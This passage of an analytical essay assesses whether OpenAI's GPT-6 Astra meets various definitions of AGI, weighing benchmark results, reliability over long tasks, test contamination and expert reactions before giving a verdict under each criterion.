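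OpenAI's own leaders did not agree either. According to Huxiu, chief executive Sam Altman had told TIME about a week earlier that the company was not quite at AGI, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, thought the company was 80% of the way there.

### Brockman's reasoning

Brockman explains himself much better in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the launch. He starts from Turing's 1950 paper, where a later passage about a "child machine" struck him more than the imitation game. Nobody can write down all the rules for answering questions, so Turing suggested building a machine that learns and teaching it with rewards and punishments. As a programmer, Brockman could solve only problems he understood, whereas a machine that learns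 might solve problems that nobody understands.

Brockman thinks Astra's use of computers shows how far this idea has come. Until recently, a model could use most software only through a connector, which is code that links the model to one program, and many programs had none. Astra looks at the screen and works the mouse and keyboard, as a person does. He calls this "almost this universal connector". A single learned skill replaces many built-in ones, and in principle it lets Astra attempt any work that people do on a computer.

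The interviewer suggested that real AGI might need a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman answered that it matters whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, but not whether it does so by changing its parameters or by writing notes to itself. He said notes had turned out to work "unreasonably" well.

He expects models to cross most people's threshold for AGI "somewhere in there", whether with the previous model, Astra or the next one, but he does not claim to know exactly where. This is a reasonable way to use a vague word, just as we can call a 30-year-old an adult without knowing the day they became one. If models are improving fast enough, people who draw the line in different places will disagree by only a few months about when it was crossed.

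The argument has two weaknesses. First, a child grows up in most respects at roughly the same time, but a model can be far above the threshold in mathematics and well below it in something else, so "somewhere in there" may be true of one ability and false of another. Second, if the standard is "most people's AGI threshold", an opinion poll could settle the matter, and Turing thought that method absurd in the paper that inspired Brockman.

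### Choosing a criterion

Since neither man supplied a criterion, a judge has to try several. OpenAI's charter supplies an obvious one for Brockman, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports the claim in those terms. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", but Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools.

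In March, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that "We've achieved AGI" (Fortune, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, 2026), defining AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg notes that he did not mention this definition in September. Gil Luria, an analyst she interviewed, thinks Astra could create such a company in theory, but calls the idea hypothetical until one person with a model, or an agent alone, has done it.

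The nearest real attempt is a shop in San Francisco that, according to Huxiu, an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind with the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop opened well before Astra's release, so its losses are weak evidence about Astra, but they show that the usual tests leave out much of running a business.

### What OpenAI built in

A judge would have to leave much of the eight-part inventory blank for Astra. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was not discussing the model's internal design. The company has said that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, that other models played a significant part in supervising the training, and that it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments". This targeted training counts as experience rather than a built-in module, but it means that OpenAI prepared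 Astra for some of the office work on which it then tested the model.

Brockman also described something like a removal experiment. Over the year, OpenAI's staff had written "skills", which are instructions that show a model the right way to do things at the company. He said a number of these made Astra's results worse, because the model found better approaches than the written ones. If removing hand-written guidance improves the results, the competence presumably comes from training. DeepMind got the same kind of evidence by removing human games from AlphaGo's training, although it published scores and Brockman gave only an impression.

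Astra can also make its own tools. ARC Prize ran it in a harness that let it write and run code while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go, and it compared its predictions with what happened. A solver that the model wrote counts in its favour, because it is closer to the model's own working than to a tool supplied by engineers. ARC Prize still treats these runs as a joint performance of model and tools, because its human players could not run code.

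### What the tests measured

OpenAI's launch results show a large spread. These are some of them, in per cent, with the scores of OpenAI's previous model and a rival from Anthropic where it gave them:

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research mathematics | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | using a computer | 72.6 | 65.7 | – |
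| Agents' Last Exam | using a computer | 59.3 | 53.6 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | programming | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | academic questions | 57.2 | – | 65.0 |
| AutomationBench | professional work | 41.4 | 18.1 | 31.4 |

The tests have no common scale, so their scores don't show that Astra is more than twice as good at mathematics as at office work. AutomationBench may be harder, and without scores from office workers we can't tell whether 41.4% is worse than a person would do. The OSWorld figure includes credit for partly finished tasks, so the share that Astra completed is probably lower. The table does show that Astra was near-perfect in mathematics but not on the other tests, even for work done on a computer, where Brockman's argument is strongest.

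Outside testers found less progress than the launch suggested. TNW reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced and five points below Fable 5.1. Astra gained about 80 Elo points on long pieces of knowledge work, which in chess would mean scoring about 61% against its predecessor. It lost about as much on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic importance, which is probably the closest of these measures to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

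OpenAI also changed five scores in its launch post, according to a Fortune comparison of saved copies reported by TNW. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford suspect "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves, and they point out that OpenAI did not disclose how many questions that test has. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replies that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, but he would like companies to explain each revision. Either way, a judge should rely more on outside tests such as ARC-AGI-3.

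Brockman relied heavily on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes and 99.9% when it also kept its earlier reasoning. Notes help a lot, as he said, but on these games they left out something important. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5, released in July, cleared every level. If a perfect score were enough for AGI, Opus 5 with that harness would have qualified.

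### How long Astra can work alone

A score on short tasks is weak evidence of whether a system could be left alone for a day. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, popularised a measure that addresses this by timing skilled people on many tasks, then estimating how long a task can take them before a model's success rate drops to a chosen level. For Astra, Huxiu gives working times of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%.

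Twelve hours is remarkable, but an employee who failed half of such assignments would soon lose the job. Requiring 80% reliability cuts the time to about a tenth, and 80% is still modest. A project of five consecutive tasks, each with an 80% chance of success, would succeed only about a third of the time unless somebody caught the mistakes.

Catching them can take a person hours. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, had GPT-5.6 move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, he told Roytburg, but he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". Astra may need less supervision, since it is better at recognising when to ask a question. In a demonstration that Huxiu describes, OpenAI asked both models for a job-search website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked for over 13 minutes and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds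 to ask which industry the person was moving into.

### What recall could explain

In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included information about those flaws, OpenAI made a second set from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that set.

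Recall probably explains part of that drop, but not necessarily most of it. GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%, so the new set may well be harder. During the second test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it cannot have remembered. The comparison is still a good reason to be cautious about the 100% result, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the comparison.

In mathematics, recall is a weaker explanation. OpenAI could see most of the original FrontierMath problems, so the 97.6% may partly reflect recall, but Astra also contributed to a new theorem about prime numbers. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this to 240, and Astra helped reduce it to 186, a result that no existing text contained. The Navier–Stokes proof should not count towards a verdict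 on Astra, because a stronger internal model found it.

### How broad the evidence is

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has links to the research community that adopted the term "AGI" in the 2000s, assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed for AGI. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found direct results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and on benchmarks for mathematics, programming, computer use and professional work. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

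Its list also includes Nilsson's employment test and the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. OpenAI's launch results cover neither. Nearly all the direct evidence therefore concerns tasks that Astra can do on a screen within a few hours, and many of the tests come from fields where a program can check the answer.

The comparison includes a newer test from Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. They proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

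Astra has a partial claim to the last of these, since ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games, though they are much simpler than commercial ones. OpenAI reported no results on films or screenplays. The launch results are therefore not enough to credit Astra with eight tasks, and some of the tasks would need human judges.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. It adds that before Marcus turned to this list, he had helped Hendrycks and colleagues develop a different definition, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard. The objection is fair for the screenplay, because hardly any well-educated adult could write one. But most people can follow a film, so failing that task would be evidence against generality. Marcus and Brundage also offered eight successes as strong evidence of generality,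 but it doesn't follow that fewer would disprove it.

### Replies to the claim

In a first reaction that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus called Astra apparently "a genuine advance" and felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of the games it played, as he had urged for years. But he objected to Huang's announcement. Forrester quotes him calling it "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether a man who sells the chips had a financial reason to make it. Huang plainly does, and his statement offered no evidence for a judge to weigh.

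Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may be right, and anyone can check his prediction, but he did not name any such thing.

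Johnson thinks Astra has not achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her premise supports a slightly different conclusion, that the claim "Astra has achieved AGI" is neither true nor false until somebody picks a definition. Evidence can then count for or against it.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to establish the term "artificial general intelligence", has used Astra. He told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is hardly a criticism, since a machine that could do whatever Goertzel can do would be well above the median adult in ability.

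Others think that the announcement came late. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could do things that nobody had trained them to do. He and Peter Norvig argued this in a 2023 essay. In February 2026 a commentary in Nature also argued that AI already had human-level intelligence, which would mean that the AGI era began before Astra. The philosopher Edward Feser replied with an essay, "No, AI does not have human-level intelligence". *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* endorses Feser's essay and calls the commentary's definition of intelligence loose and wishful. Astra cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what intelligence is and both had made up their minds before it came out.

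### The verdict under each criterion

| Criterion | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Broad ability through language (Agüera y Arcas) | plentiful | met, but by earlier models too |
| Learned competence in mathematics | a new theorem and high scores, but an undisclosed design | probably met |
| "Competent AGI": the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | superb at mathematics, few comparisons with people elsewhere | plausible, not established |
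| A well-educated adult on all ten abilities | long-term memory in doubt | not established |
| Any human skill, learned as efficiently as people learn it (ARC Prize) | better than people at one kind of game | not established |
| Eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | partial evidence on one | not established |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | mixed office scores, unreliable on long tasks | not met on this evidence |
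| A company worth $1 billion (Huang, in March) | none | not met |

Long-term memory is the hardest of these to judge. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories. A feature that OpenAI introduced as experimental now lets Astra keep notes across long sessions in the company's coding tool and search its earlier work. If notes count as memory, as Brockman thinks they should, Astra would get some of the points. But Huxiu observes that Astra discards the notation it invents for a game when the game ends, and cannot build on it in the next one.

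Brockman's claim of an "AGI era" is therefore defensible only under the looser criteria, and the loosest would have justified the same announcement years earlier. The evidence supports a narrower but still impressive claim, that Astra had learned to do research-level mathematics and to master unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most people need.

Later models have strengthened that narrower claim. By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, and Levent Alpöge had released the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude. These gains came in the two areas where Astra was already strongest, so they barely change the verdicts in the lower half of the table. Changing those would require comparing a current model with ordinary adults across all ten abilities, or leaving it in charge of a real job for several months.
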